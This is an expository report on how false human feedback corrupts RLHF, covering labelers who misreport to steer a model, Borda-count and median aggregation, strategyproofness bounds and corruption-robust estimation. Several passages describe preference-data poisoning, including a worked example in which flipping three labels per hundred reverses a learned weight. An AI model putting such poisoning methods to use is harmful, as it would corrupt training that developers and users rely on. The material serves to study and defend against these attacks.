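# Strategic and adversarial corruption of human feedback

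## How preference data trains a model, and two accounts of bad data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. A person called a labeler reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. The developer collects many of these records, uses them to work out how to score any answer, and trains the model to produce answers that score well. Developers use this method because people can recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

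Some of the records may be false. A labeler may lie to pull the model toward her own views, an intruder may tamper with the file, or a tired worker may click without reading. Researchers have modelled this in two ways, both starting from the same training procedure. One treats labelers as people with a stake in the finished model, who misreport when it benefits them. The other assumes that some limited share of the data may be wrong in any way.

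### From comparisons to a trained model

Most of the theory concerns the offline setting, in which the developer learns from a dataset fixed in advance. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the usual sequence, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example. The developer first trains a language model on text. Existing models then write several responses to each prompt in a set, and labelers rank the responses. The developer uses the rankings to fit a reward model, a function that gives every response a score, and finally tunes the language model to produce responses that score highly.

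To get from rankings to numbers, the developer needs an assumption about how labelers choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two outputs have equal rewards, the labeler has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A reward difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better output, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. An honest labeler will therefore choose the worse output 27% of the time when the difference is 1, so a single odd label does not show that the labeler is dishonest. Adding ten points to every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged, since the formula uses only differences.

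The theory usually assumes that the reward is linear. A known, fixed function φ turns each prompt and output into a list of d numbers, called features. In practice, the features come from the language model with its last layer removed. The reward parameter θ is an unknown list of d weights, one for each feature. The reward, r = θ · φ, is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

Maximum-likelihood fitting selects the θ under which the labels in the dataset would have been most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression, the standard statistical tool for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to reward differences. Every label shifts θ during fitting, and the less probable a label is under the current θ, the more it shifts it. False labels are often improbable, so they often have a larger effect.

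The last step is to choose a policy, the rule by which the trained model chooses its outputs. The developer looks for the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model as it stood before this stage. Halpern and colleagues point out that when the penalty is weak, a small gap in reward between two responses can shift a large amount of probability from one to the other, so a slight error in the fitted reward can become a large one in the model's behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference labels. Bad labels still affect the policy, because it depends on the same comparisons through what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls an implicit reward difference.

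### Coverage and pessimism

Two datasets of equal size can differ greatly in what we can learn from them. Coverage is how well we can learn from a dataset's comparisons about the outputs a policy would produce. Zhu and colleagues show why coverage matters with an example of four outputs, slightly simplified here. The true weights are −1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second, and the dataset holds n comparisons.

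| Output | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | with B, n − 1 times |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | with A, n − 1 times; with C, once |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | with B, once |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

A and B differ only in the second feature, so the many comparisons between them give an accurate estimate of the second weight. The developer can learn about the first weight only from the single comparison of B with C. C is better by exactly 1, so an honest labeler picks it with probability 73%. In the other 27% of cases the label favours B, the fitted first weight comes out positive, and A and B look like the best outputs when they are by far the worst. Zhu and colleagues prove that with data of this kind, the expected suboptimality (the shortfall against the best policy) stays at 0.1 or more however large n becomes.

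Their remedy is pessimism. The developer keeps every θ that fits the data reasonably well, a collection known as a confidence set, and judges each policy by the θ in that set under which it does worst. The policy with the best worst case wins:

chosen policy = the π that maximises [ the minimum, over θ in the confidence set, of the expected reward of π under θ ]

In the example, one comparison gives very little information about the first weight, so the confidence set includes strongly negative values for it, and A and B both have a very bad worst case. C and D do not depend on that weight. Once there are enough comparisons of A with B to rule out a negative second weight, the pessimistic choice is D, the right answer. Before that, it is C, which is only 0.1 worse. The guaranteed shortfall now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

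No labeler ever compared D with anything. The data cover it all the same, because A differs from B in exactly the way that D differs from C. Coverage is thus a matter of directions in feature space, and the theory measures it there. Let Σ be the average of x xᵀ over the dataset, where x is the difference in features between the two outputs in a comparison. The coverage coefficient of a policy is √(φ̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̄), where φ̄ is the average feature vector of the outputs that the policy produces, and a large value means poor coverage. With 10,000 comparisons the coefficient is about 1 for D and 100 for B. Up to constants, the guarantee for the pessimistic method is

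suboptimality ≤ √(d / n) × the coverage coefficient of the best policy.

Good coverage of the best policy is therefore enough here. Some defences against false labels need a stronger condition, uniform coverage, which means that the dataset is informative about every policy that training could produce.

Pessimism protects against having too little data, but much less against false data, because the size and position of the confidence set depend on the assumption that labelers answered honestly. In the example with four outputs, A is better than B by 0.1, so honest labelers choose A in 52.5% of comparisons. If someone changes three of every hundred labels from A to B, A's share falls to 49.5% and the fitted second weight turns negative. As the dataset grows, the confidence set shrinks around a value with the wrong sign, and the pessimistic method chooses C over D with increasing apparent certainty.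 The loss is small here only because the true gap between C and D is small.

### One false label, two explanations

In one example of a false entry, a labeler compares two answers to a cooking question that differ mainly in tone, one formal and one chatty. The labeler prefers the formal answer but marks the chatty one as better.

She may have lied for a purpose. Suppose that, on political questions, the formal answers tend to set out the other party's case. A lower weight on formality would then tilt the trained model toward her politics, and the only drawback for her would be a slightly worse recipe. If the developer changed the method so that the lie no longer moved the model her way, she would have no reason to tell it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar motive, in which labelers might misreport to amplify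 particular biases and reinforce narratives that suit their views, but it reports no case of this. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, think the motive arises as soon as labelers understand the rule that combines their answers.

The same entry could also come from an intruder who edited the file, a bug that swapped two columns, or a worker who had stopped reading. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) covers all of these with one assumption. An attacker inspects the whole dataset and then alters up to a share ε of its entries in any way, changing the labels, the features of the outputs, or both. If ε is 1%, the attacker can alter up to 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons, and the rest are untouched. Mandal and colleagues intend the assumption to cover ordinary noise from crowd workers as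 well as malice, and it leaves open why an entry is false.

The strategic account restricts labelers' motives by assuming that each has preferences over the finished policy and lies only to serve them. It does not limit how much they lie, so all the labelers may be lying on all of their comparisons. The formal version does restrict how they lie. A lying labeler must answer as though she held some other reward parameter, which she chooses, and she cannot alter the outputs she compares. A method is strategyproof if no such lie ever benefits a labeler, whatever the other labelers report.

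The adversarial account limits only how much of the data is corrupted. It assumes nothing about the motive behind a false entry or its content, so the entry can be senseless, spiteful or skillfully placed. But the guarantee holds only while the corrupted share is at most ε, and the developer has to choose ε without being able to see which entries are false.

Both accounts depart from the usual pipeline, which, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, treats labelers as interchangeable and conflicting labels as noisy observations of one shared truth. The Bradley-Terry formula already includes this kind of noise, which averages out as the dataset grows if coverage is good. Lies that push in the same direction do not average out, and neither does tampering, as altering three labels in every hundred showed.

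In this report, a "strategic" labeler is a self-interested one, whose behaviour the developer can change by changing how much they gain from lying. Some papers on attacks use the word to mean calculated rather than random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes an attacker who "can strategically flip preference labels" to drive the model toward a policy he has chosen, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes one who "strategically selects which comparisons to corrupt". The defence in Yang and colleagues' paper doesn't use the attacker's goal. It assumes he flips at most K labels, and its bounds hold for every possible choice of those labels, including choices that wouldn't help him.

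### Where the two accounts come from

The strategic account comes from voting theory. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 showed that when three or more outcomes can win, any deterministic voting rule either lets one fixed voter decide or sometimes lets a voter gain by misstating her preferences. Later work looked for special conditions under which a rule can avoid both problems. In 1980, Hervé Moulin studied voters who each have a favourite point on a line and prefer points closer to it. For such voters, taking the median of the reported favourites is strategyproof, meaning that no one gains by misreporting. A voter whose favourite is above the median cannot move it by exaggerating, and reporting a point below it can only move the result further from her favourite. The wider field is mechanism design, which An and Du call "inverse game theory". The designer starts with the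 result she wants and writes rules under which self-interested people will produce it. Auctions are the classic application.

The adversarial account comes from robust statistics, particularly a 1964 paper by Peter Huber on estimating the centre of a distribution when a small fraction of the observations comes from a different one. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits it with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to hold only approximately. Huber's estimators lie between the mean and the median. A single extreme observation can move the mean any distance but can barely move the median. The median therefore appears in both the strategic and adversarial accounts, in the first because people gain nothing by exaggerating and in the second because outliers do little harm.

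Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote that earlier work on corrupted feedback differs from theirs in perspective, "strategic vs. adversarial", and in technique, "mechanism design vs. robust offline RL". The first adversarial work they cite is the 2024 version of the paper by Mandal and colleagues, whose lead author, Debmalya Mandal of the University of Warwick, also co-wrote the strategic paper. Both papers assume linear rewards and Bradley-Terry labelers, build confidence sets, and choose policies pessimistically. Kleine Buening and colleagues fit a separate reward parameter for each labeler and combine the parameters with a median, while Mandal and colleagues pool the comparisons and fit θ to only the most probable 1 − ε fraction of them.

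## The strategic account: labelers who misreport to steer the model

In the strategic account, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labelers represent the wider population whose preferences the developer wants to serve. A labeler who lies still belongs to that population, so her true preferences still count toward social welfare. Throwing out her labels would keep the lie from affecting the model, but it would also leave out her preferences, so a better remedy is a method that gives her no reason to lie.

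Misreporting to steer the model only makes sense if labelers care what the model does, and there is some reason to think they could. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses existing records of people's choices about kidney allocation, charitable food deliveries, trolley problems and chatbot answers. It estimates a reward parameter for each person and calculates how each would fare under models trained in different ways. The chatbot data came from 2,387 labelers, some of whom would fare worse under ordinary RLHF than if the model picked between answers at random. Those labelers would be better off with a different model, and the training procedure lets them influence the model only through their labels.

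How much a labeler could gain by misreporting depends on the kind of disagreement. If everyone wants the same thing, the best policy for the group is also the best for each member, and lying gains nothing. In the kidney and food data, people differed mostly in how strongly they held their preferences. In the trolley problems and the chatbot answers, they disagreed about which option was better, so the motive to lie is stronger.

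The strategic account is useful even if few labelers misreport strategically, because with some training methods one such labeler can do serious damage. Many labelers have little reason to steer the model, such as someone paid by the task to judge answers for a product she will never use. But if no labeler can gain by misreporting, the developer does not need to find out who is honest or what share of the labels is false.

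### The formal model

Kleine Buening and colleagues consider k labelers, each with her own reward parameter θᵢ. Labeler i values a policy at Jᵢ, the expected reward of its outputs under θᵢ. Social welfare is the average of J₁ to Jₖ. The developer gives each labeler n comparisons, fixed in advance. An honest labeler answers them according to θᵢ, and a lying one according to a false parameter, θ̃ᵢ.

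In this notation, a method is strategyproof if, for every labeler i, every false parameter θ̃ᵢ and every set of labels from the other labelers,

expected Jᵢ when i labels according to θᵢ ≥ expected Jᵢ when i labels according to θ̃ᵢ.

Both sides of the comparison use her true preferences to value the policy. She cares about what the model does, so she gains nothing from a lie that changes the fitted reward but not the policy. Honesty must be her best choice even if she knows exactly what the others answered. Full strategyproofness greatly reduces welfare, so the researchers also define an approximate version, in which no labeler can gain more than a small amount η, the incentive gap, by lying.

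The definition compares expected outcomes, and it treats a lie as a change in how a labeler answers in general. Letting her flip individual labels would have been simpler, but honest labels contain mistakes, about 27 in every 100 when the true difference in reward is 1. An honest labeler who could revise her answers would want to reverse those 27, and the revised labels would describe her preferences better than the originals. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that counting such changes as lies would blur the line between manipulation and "post hoc noise correction".

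Their definition does not fully separate the two, because a false parameter can be a multiple of the true one. A labeler who answers as though her θ were five times as large picks the better output 99.3% of the time. This removes nearly all of the 27 mistakes, but the definition still counts it as a misreport. Whether ordinary RLHF rewards lying depends partly on this kind of exaggeration.

### Two methods that reward a lie

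Kleine Buening and colleagues first test the definition on methods designed for labelers who disagree. Pessimistic Social Welfare, which Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits a parameter for each labeler and then selects the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate of average reward. The example below has enough data for the method to recover each labeler's reported parameter exactly, so pessimism has no effect.

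Labeler 1 has θ₁ = (1, 0) and cares only about the first feature. Labeler 2 has θ₂ = (0, 1) and cares only about the second. The model can produce output a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or output b, with features (3/4, 0).

| | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|
| True value to labeler 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| True value to labeler 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| True average | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Value to labeler 1 if she reports (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
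| Average that the method calculates after the lie | 1/4 | 3/8 |

The method picks a if both labelers are honest, but b if labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature. Her value then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and average welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

The lie would be hard to spot. Asked to compare a with b, an honest labeler 1 would choose b 56% of the time, and the lying one chooses it 68% of the time. She could also get b by reporting (3, 0), which exaggerates her real preference threefold. Labeler 2 can lie in response. If labeler 1 reports (1, −1) and labeler 2 reports (0, 2), the method goes back to a. Labeler 1 can then report (2, −2) and get b. They can continue until one of them reaches the largest parameter that the method allows, and by then the developer can learn very little from the reports about how much either labeler cares.

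MaxMin-RLHF, another method from 2024, picks the policy that is best for the worst-off labeler. With the same two outputs and θ₂ = (1/2, 1/2), labeler 2 gets 1/2 from a and 3/8 from b. If both labelers report honestly, the method picks a, which gives each of them 1/2. Labeler 1 can again report (1, −1), which makes a appear worth 0 to her. The method then picks b, which raises her true value to 3/4 and lowers labeler 2's to 3/8. Average welfare rises from 1/2 to 9/16, but the worst-off labeler, whom the method is supposed to help, gets less than under honest reporting.

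### One labeler against the rest

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method that rewards lying can produce a policy that is far from optimal. Their construction, which the numbers here illustrate, uses a feature that nobody cares about.

Ten labelers have θ = (1, 0, 0), and an eleventh has (0, 1, 0). Output a has features of about (0.9999, 0, 0), so it gives each of the ten almost 1 and the eleventh nothing. Output b has features of about (0, 0.01, 0.99995). No labeler values the third feature, so b gives the eleventh labeler 0.01 and the others nothing. Honest reports lead to output a, with average welfare of 0.91.

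Suppose that the method accepts parameters up to length 10, and the eleventh labeler reports (0, 0, 10). On her report, b is worth 9.9995. The ten honest labelers' values for a add up to 9.9990. Pessimistic Social Welfare therefore picks b, and average welfare falls to 0.0009, about a thousandth of what it was. We can bring that ratio as close to zero as we like by making b's second feature smaller, which is why Kleine Buening and colleagues call the misalignment "arbitrarily large". The liar gains only 0.01. The model assumes that she lies for any gain, however much the lie harms the others, so a small incentive gap alone is little evidence of how much harm a lie can do.

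The construction requires the honest labelers' preferences to be mild compared with the largest report the method accepts, since otherwise one labeler could not outweigh ten. It also requires the method to estimate each labeler's parameter separately. If two outputs differ by 1 in some feature, a labeler who gives that feature a weight of 4.6 picks the output with more of it 99% of the time, and a labeler who gives it a weight of 10 does so 99.995% of the time. Their records look almost the same, but the second labeler has more than twice the influence on the average.

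This attack is much weaker against ordinary RLHF, which pools the labels without recording who gave them, so the liar supplies only one label in eleven however large a parameter she invents. When two outputs differ by 1 in only the first feature, the ten honest labelers choose the output with more of it 73% of the time and the liar 50%, so the pooled share is 71%. When they differ by 1 in only the third feature, the honest labelers split evenly and the liar always chooses the output with more of it, so the pooled share is only 55%. The pooled fit therefore scores a at about 0.9 and b at about 0.2, and a wins comfortably.

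### Ordinary RLHF as a Borda count

Pooling does not remove the incentive to lie, though. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that RLHF on pooled labels implicitly follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which Kleine Buening and colleagues cite as a source of incentives to misreport. An and Du see this as one case of a broader pattern in which training objectives combine people's preferences by some rule, whether or not the developer meant to choose one.

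Under the Borda count, each voter ranks the options and gives each one a point for every option she places below it. The option with the most points wins. To see how RLHF arrives at the same ranking, suppose that every output has its own freely adjustable score r, and that labelers compare every pair of outputs equally often, m times each. Maximum-likelihood fitting adjusts the scores until, for each output, the predicted number of wins equals the number in the data:

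wins of A in the data = the sum, over every other output X, of m / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(X)))

The right-hand side is larger for outputs with higher scores, so the scores rank outputs by how many comparisons they win. A labeler's ranking gives an output one win for each output below it, so total wins are Borda points. The score ranking can differ from the Borda ranking if labelers compare some pairs more often than others, or if a linear reward has too few features to give every output its own score.

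Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards lying. Suppose three labelers compare four outputs without noise. Two rank them A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. A wins 8 comparisons, B wins 7, C wins 3 and D wins none, so A gets the highest score.

The third labeler would rather have B. She already ranks B first, so she can't raise its score, but she can lower A's by answering as though her ranking were B, C, D, A. A now has 6 wins and B still has 7, so B gets the highest score. She has changed only two of the 18 labels, A against C and A against D. In direct comparisons, two of the three labelers still prefer A to B.

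To do this safely, she needs to know something about the other labelers' rankings. If the first two had ranked the outputs A, C, B, D, the same lie would leave A and C tied with 6 wins each and B behind them with 5. The model might then end up producing C, which she likes less than A. A labeler who is one of thousands and sees only her own comparisons usually can't tell which situation she is in. If a method isn't strategyproof, some labeler in some situation could benefit from lying, but she may have no practical way to find the lie that would work.

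### Ordinary RLHF as a randomly drawn labeler

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They study the same pooled training, which they call anonymous RLHF, but their deployed model receives pairs of options and chooses one from each pair at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula and the fitted reward. They prove that everyone's expected welfare is then the same as under a simple procedure that, for each pair, draws one of the labelers who judged it and gives the answer she would give.

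The proof uses the same property of the fit as the Borda argument. Fitting makes predicted wins equal actual wins or, with a linear reward, makes the two totals agree for each feature. A person's welfare under a linear reward depends only on those totals. The model may get individual pairs wrong, but the errors cancel when we add up its effect on any one person. This requires pairs to occur in the same proportions in use as in training, because otherwise the errors are weighted differently and may not cancel.

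When labels contain no noise, this means a labeler does best by reporting her true preferences. She has one vote on each pair, and voting for the option she likes less can only lower the chance that the model chooses the one she prefers. If every labeler also provides the same share of the labels on every pair, the outcome matches a random dictatorship, in which the developer picks one labeler at random and follows her preferences.

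Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the result changes when labels are noisy. A labeler can then exaggerate by voting for her preferred option more often than an honest labeler would, which makes the model choose it slightly more often. Exaggerating more always helps her more, so no amount of exaggeration is optimal. If she provides 1% of the labels and the reward difference is 1, she can raise the model's chance of choosing her option by at most 0.27 percentage points.

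This exaggeration is fairly mild. Every label she changes now names the option she really prefers, so it is hard to call the label false. But the developer loses information about the strength of preferences, because the noise in honest labels reflects how much each labeler cares. If all labelers exaggerate as much as they can, the outcome is the same as with noise-free labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF is already close to that outcome when labelers are decisive on every pair. Their bound on the gap shrinks exponentially as labelers become more decisive, but the rate depends on each labeler's smallest reward difference on any pair, so a few near-ties are enough to weaken the bound.

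### Why both results hold

The four-output example shows how the two results fit together. Suppose the third labeler values B at 3, A at 2, C at 1 and D at 0. The table gives the expected value to her of the model's output when she labels honestly and when she puts A last. The labels are the same in every row, and only how the model uses the fitted scores changes.

| How the model uses the scores | Honest | After the lie |
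|---|---|---|
| Always produces the highest-scoring output | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Receives all six pairs equally often and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula | 2.22 | 2.06 |
| Receives only the pair A and B and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula | 2.33 | 2.61 |

In the first row, a small change in the win counts reverses the order of A and B, so lying benefits the labeler. The second row meets the conditions set by Wojtowicz and colleagues. In that row, the third labeler has given up her votes for A over C and A over D, and she gets C and D more often as a result.

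In the third row, training and deployment no longer match. Labelers judged all six pairs, but users only ask the model to choose between A and B. The lie about C and D therefore does not hurt the third labeler, and it still lowers A's score. The fitted chance that the model picks B over A rises from 33% to 61%, although only one in three labels on that pair favours B. So a labeler can gain by lying even when the model chooses at random in proportion to its scores, if labelers judge comparisons that will not come up later.

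A deployed language model usually falls somewhere between always choosing the top-scoring output and reproducing label frequencies. Its position depends on the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus the penalty is

probability of an output ∝ its probability under the earlier model × e^(r / β)

Suppose the earlier model was equally likely to produce either of two outputs. With β = 1, the odds between them match the Bradley-Terry formula. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1, so in practice the model always produces the output with the higher score. Now suppose the model in the example can produce any of the four outputs and starts with equal probabilities. The third labeler's lie lowers her value slightly when β = 1, from 2.33 to 2.30, but raises it from 2.00 to 2.99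 when β = 0.1.

The top-scoring model looks closer to practice. The paper that introduced DPO used 0.1 as its default value of β, and developers run RLHF to get outputs that score well, so reproducing the spread of opinion among labelers would defeat much of the purpose. Matching queries are also hard to arrange for a chatbot, because its users bring prompts that no labeler saw and want a written answer, not a choice between two. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not know the distribution of queries in advance. Ordinary RLHF is therefore probably manipulable as developers now use it, although a single labeler in a large pool will rarely be able to change which output scores highest. A group that agreed on the same lie would have a much better chance.

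## Aggregation rules that remove the gain from lying, and their cost

Strategyproof training methods ensure that no labeler gains by lying, but they may greatly reduce social welfare, and collecting more data does not fix this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible social welfare, where k is the number of labelers. A strategyproof method can beat this limit only if there are restrictions on what the model can produce or what labelers can want.

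### Turning an RLHF problem into an election

The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, any voting rule without randomness that lets three or more candidates win must either always follow one voter, called the dictator, or sometimes let a voter gain by lying. With two candidates, majority rule is strategyproof because voting for the less-liked candidate can only help that candidate. With three, a voter whose favourite has no chance of winning may do better by ranking her second choice first.

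Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an RLHF problem that works like an election. The model can answer a single prompt with m different outputs, which are the candidates. The first output has features (1, 0, 0, ...), the second (0, 1, 0, ...), and so on, so each weight in a labeler's reward parameter is the value she places on one output, and she can rank the outputs in any order. She values her favourite at 1, her second choice at 1 − δ, where δ is tiny, and everything else at close to 0. A training method that turns the labelers' parameters into an output is then a voting rule, and if the method is strategyproof, so is the rule. By the theorem, either one labeler dictates the output or the method can produce at most two of the m outputs, whatever the labelers report.

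Suppose a method always picks the output that one particular labeler out of ten likes best. She likes output A best and B almost as much, while the other nine like B best and A least. The method produces A, which is worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, so average welfare is 0.1. B would have given an average of almost 1. If a method can produce only two outputs and all ten labelers agree that two others are the best, average welfare is even lower, close to zero.

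Adding randomness to the rule does not help. Gibbard later extended his theorem to rules that use lotteries, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use a version in which every strategyproof rule is a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only choose between a fixed pair of candidates. In their example, each labeler has a different favourite, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else, and all labelers share a second choice worth 1 − δ. This compromise would give average welfare close to 1, but no dictator picks it. Although a fixed pair might include it, if any of a thousand outputs could be the compromise, the fixed pairs will produce at least one of them at most 0.2% of the time. When that one is the compromise, ten labelers again get an average of about 0.1.

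This argument doesn't depend on estimation error. Even a developer who knows every reported parameter exactly may be unable to use the reports' information about the compromise without giving someone a reason to lie. The limit is also tight when every output is worth at least zero to everyone. If the developer picks one of the k labelers at random and gives her what she likes best, each labeler has a 1/k chance of her best outcome, so her expected value is at least 1/k of the most any policy could give her.

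### Why a median resists exaggeration

The theorem does not apply when there are only two possible outcomes, so one way around it is to split the problem into two-way choices. Suppose the model's answers can range from −1 (very informal) to 1 (very formal), and three labelers give formality weights of −0.2, −0.3 and 0.4. The mean is −0.03, so a developer who maximises average reward makes the model informal. If the third labeler reports 4 instead of 0.4, the mean rises to 1.17 and the model becomes formal.

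The median is −0.2 in both cases. As in Moulin's rule for voters on a line, the third labeler can only move the median further from her own preference, and the other two already have the informal model they want. With an odd number of labelers, the median has the sign that most of them report, so it amounts to a majority vote on the direction.

Taking the median of each weight would also have kept the lone liar in the earlier example of eleven labelers from changing the result. Ten of them report (1, 0, 0), so the median is (1, 0, 0) whatever the eleventh reports.

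A milder remedy is a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. It limits how far one report can move the result, but it usually still rewards exaggeration. For example, if the reports are −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the trimmed mean is −0.07. If the labeler at 0.2 reports 4 instead, the developer drops her report as the highest, 0.5 takes its place in the average, and the mean rises to 0.03. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, found in theory and in an experiment that voters kept exaggerating under all but the most extreme levels of trimming. The maximum level of trimming leaves only the median.

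The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't account for how strongly people care. If the honest weights are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, the mean is 0.23 and a formal model is better for the group, with average welfare of 0.23. But the median is −0.1, so two labelers with a weak preference outvote one with a strong preference. The model becomes informal, and average welfare is −0.23. The developer can't fix this by giving strong reports more influence, because a labeler whose true weight is 0.1 could then report 0.9 and gain the same influence.

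### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues base their method on the median. The method's name refers to maximum-likelihood estimates (MLEs), the reward parameters that ordinary fitting produces. The developer needs to know which labeler gave each label, and then takes four steps.

1. Fit a separate reward parameter to each labeler's own n comparisons.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate.
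3. Pick one parameter from each labeler's set and take the median of the first weights, the median of the second weights, and so on. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks and keep all the resulting medians.
4. Choose a policy pessimistically, judging each one by the median in this collection under which it does worst.

The formality example shows how the steps work when data are limited. Suppose the three estimates are again −0.2, −0.3 and 0.4, each with a margin of error of 0.25. The true median could then be anywhere from −0.45 to 0.05. An informal model would be bad if it were 0.05, and a formal one would be much worse if it were −0.45. A formality of 0 has the best worst case because it neither gains nor loses anything. If the margin shrinks to 0.1, the possible medians run from −0.3 to −0.1, which are all negative, so the model becomes informal.

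### The hyperrectangle assumption

With several features, the method is strategyproof only if the model can set each feature independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average feature vectors of all available policies form a hyperrectangle, which is a box with any number of dimensions. If formality and length can each range from −1 to 1, every combination must be available, including very formal and very short. The best policy for a given θ then sets each feature to its highest value if its weight is positive and to its lowest if its weight is negative, so the problem becomes d separate two-way votes, one per feature.

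The method escapes the 1/k limit because the box assumption rules out cases like the election used in the proof. In that election, each output has its own feature, so producing more of one output means producing less of another. The feature averages always add up to 1, and no policy can set all of them high. The box assumption also restricts what labelers can want, since a labeler who likes formal answers must like them equally whether they are long or short.

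Without the assumption, people can gain by lying even when the developer uses a median. In the following example, the model can produce one of three outputs, each with its own feature, and the developer picks the one with the highest median value.

| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Labeler 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Labeler 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Median, honest reports | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
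| Median if labeler 1 reports 1 for B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

If all labelers report honestly, the method picks C, which labeler 1 values at 0. If she exaggerates how much she likes B, the method picks B, and she gets 0.8. Total welfare falls from 1.9 to 1.8. As the theorem describes, she supports her second choice because her favourite can't win.

A language model is unlikely to satisfy the assumption exactly. Detailed answers are rarely short, for instance, and a cautious answer to a dangerous request usually leaves something out. The usual penalty for drifting from the earlier model can also let a labeler gain by misreporting. With the penalty, the policy no longer jumps to one extreme or the other, so a median weight of 0.4 pushes the model further than a median weight of 0.1. If the reports are −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the middle labeler can report 0.4 and get a more formal model. She can move the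 median only as far as the next labeler's report, so she would gain little in a large pool with similar views.

### What the method guarantees

If the developer knew each labeler's reported parameter exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof under the box assumption. Estimation error brings back a small gain from lying. In the example with a margin of 0.25, the labeler at −0.2 wants an informal model but gets a neutral one, because the medians extend slightly above zero. If she labels as though her weight were −0.4, the medians run from −0.55 to −0.05, the model becomes informal, and she gains 0.2. Exaggerating also makes it less likely that her fitted weight will have the wrong sign by chance, as sometimes happens to honest labelers whose weights are close to zero.

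The gain stays small because a labeler can profit this way only when her weight is close enough to zero for estimation error to obscure its sign, and a weight close to zero means that she doesn't care much about that feature. Leaving out logarithms and constants, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the incentive gap is at most

η ≈ κ √(d / n),

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. Four times as many comparisons halve the gap. The factor κ is the coverage coefficient of whichever policy the labeler's data cover worst, so the guarantee needs uniform coverage, because the other labelers' reports could push the model toward any policy. A labeler cannot change κ by lying, since it depends on which outputs the developer asks her to compare. The researchers also consider a weaker promise, that honesty is nearly the best choice when everyone else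 is honest. For that, the data only have to cover the policy that honest labeling would produce.

The constant grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, because a labeler who almost always picks the same output reveals little about how much she prefers it. It includes a factor of about 22 if rewards can reach 3, and about 150 if they can reach 5.

When labelers report honestly, the shortfall in social welfare is at most, again up to logarithms and constants,

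suboptimality ≈ √(d / k) + k √(d / n) × the coverage coefficient of the best policy,

where the coefficient comes from the labeler whose data cover that policy worst. The same bound holds when labelers exaggerate in the way that suits them best. They exaggerate in the direction of their true preferences, which only makes it easier for the method to get the signs right.

The first term, √(d/k), comes from using a median instead of a mean. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat labelers as independent draws from a population without extreme outliers and conclude that the median approaches the mean as more labelers join. This also requires the population's median and mean to be equal, as they are when preferences are spread symmetrically. If two-thirds of the population have a weight of −0.1 and one-third have 0.9, the median stays near −0.1 and the mean near 0.23, however many labelers the developer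 recruits. So the method approaches the best policy in a symmetric population, but it can keep choosing the wrong side when a minority cares much more than the majority.

The second term, k√(d/n), comes from estimating every labeler's parameter from limited data. It grows with the number of labelers, but the first term shrinks only when there are many of them. Community Alignment, the chatbot dataset described earlier, has about 57 comparisons from each of 2,387 labelers, and Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse it using 15 features. With those numbers, k√(d/n) is about 1,200, so the bound is too loose to be useful for rewards of ordinary size. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take more than eight billion comparisons from every labeler.

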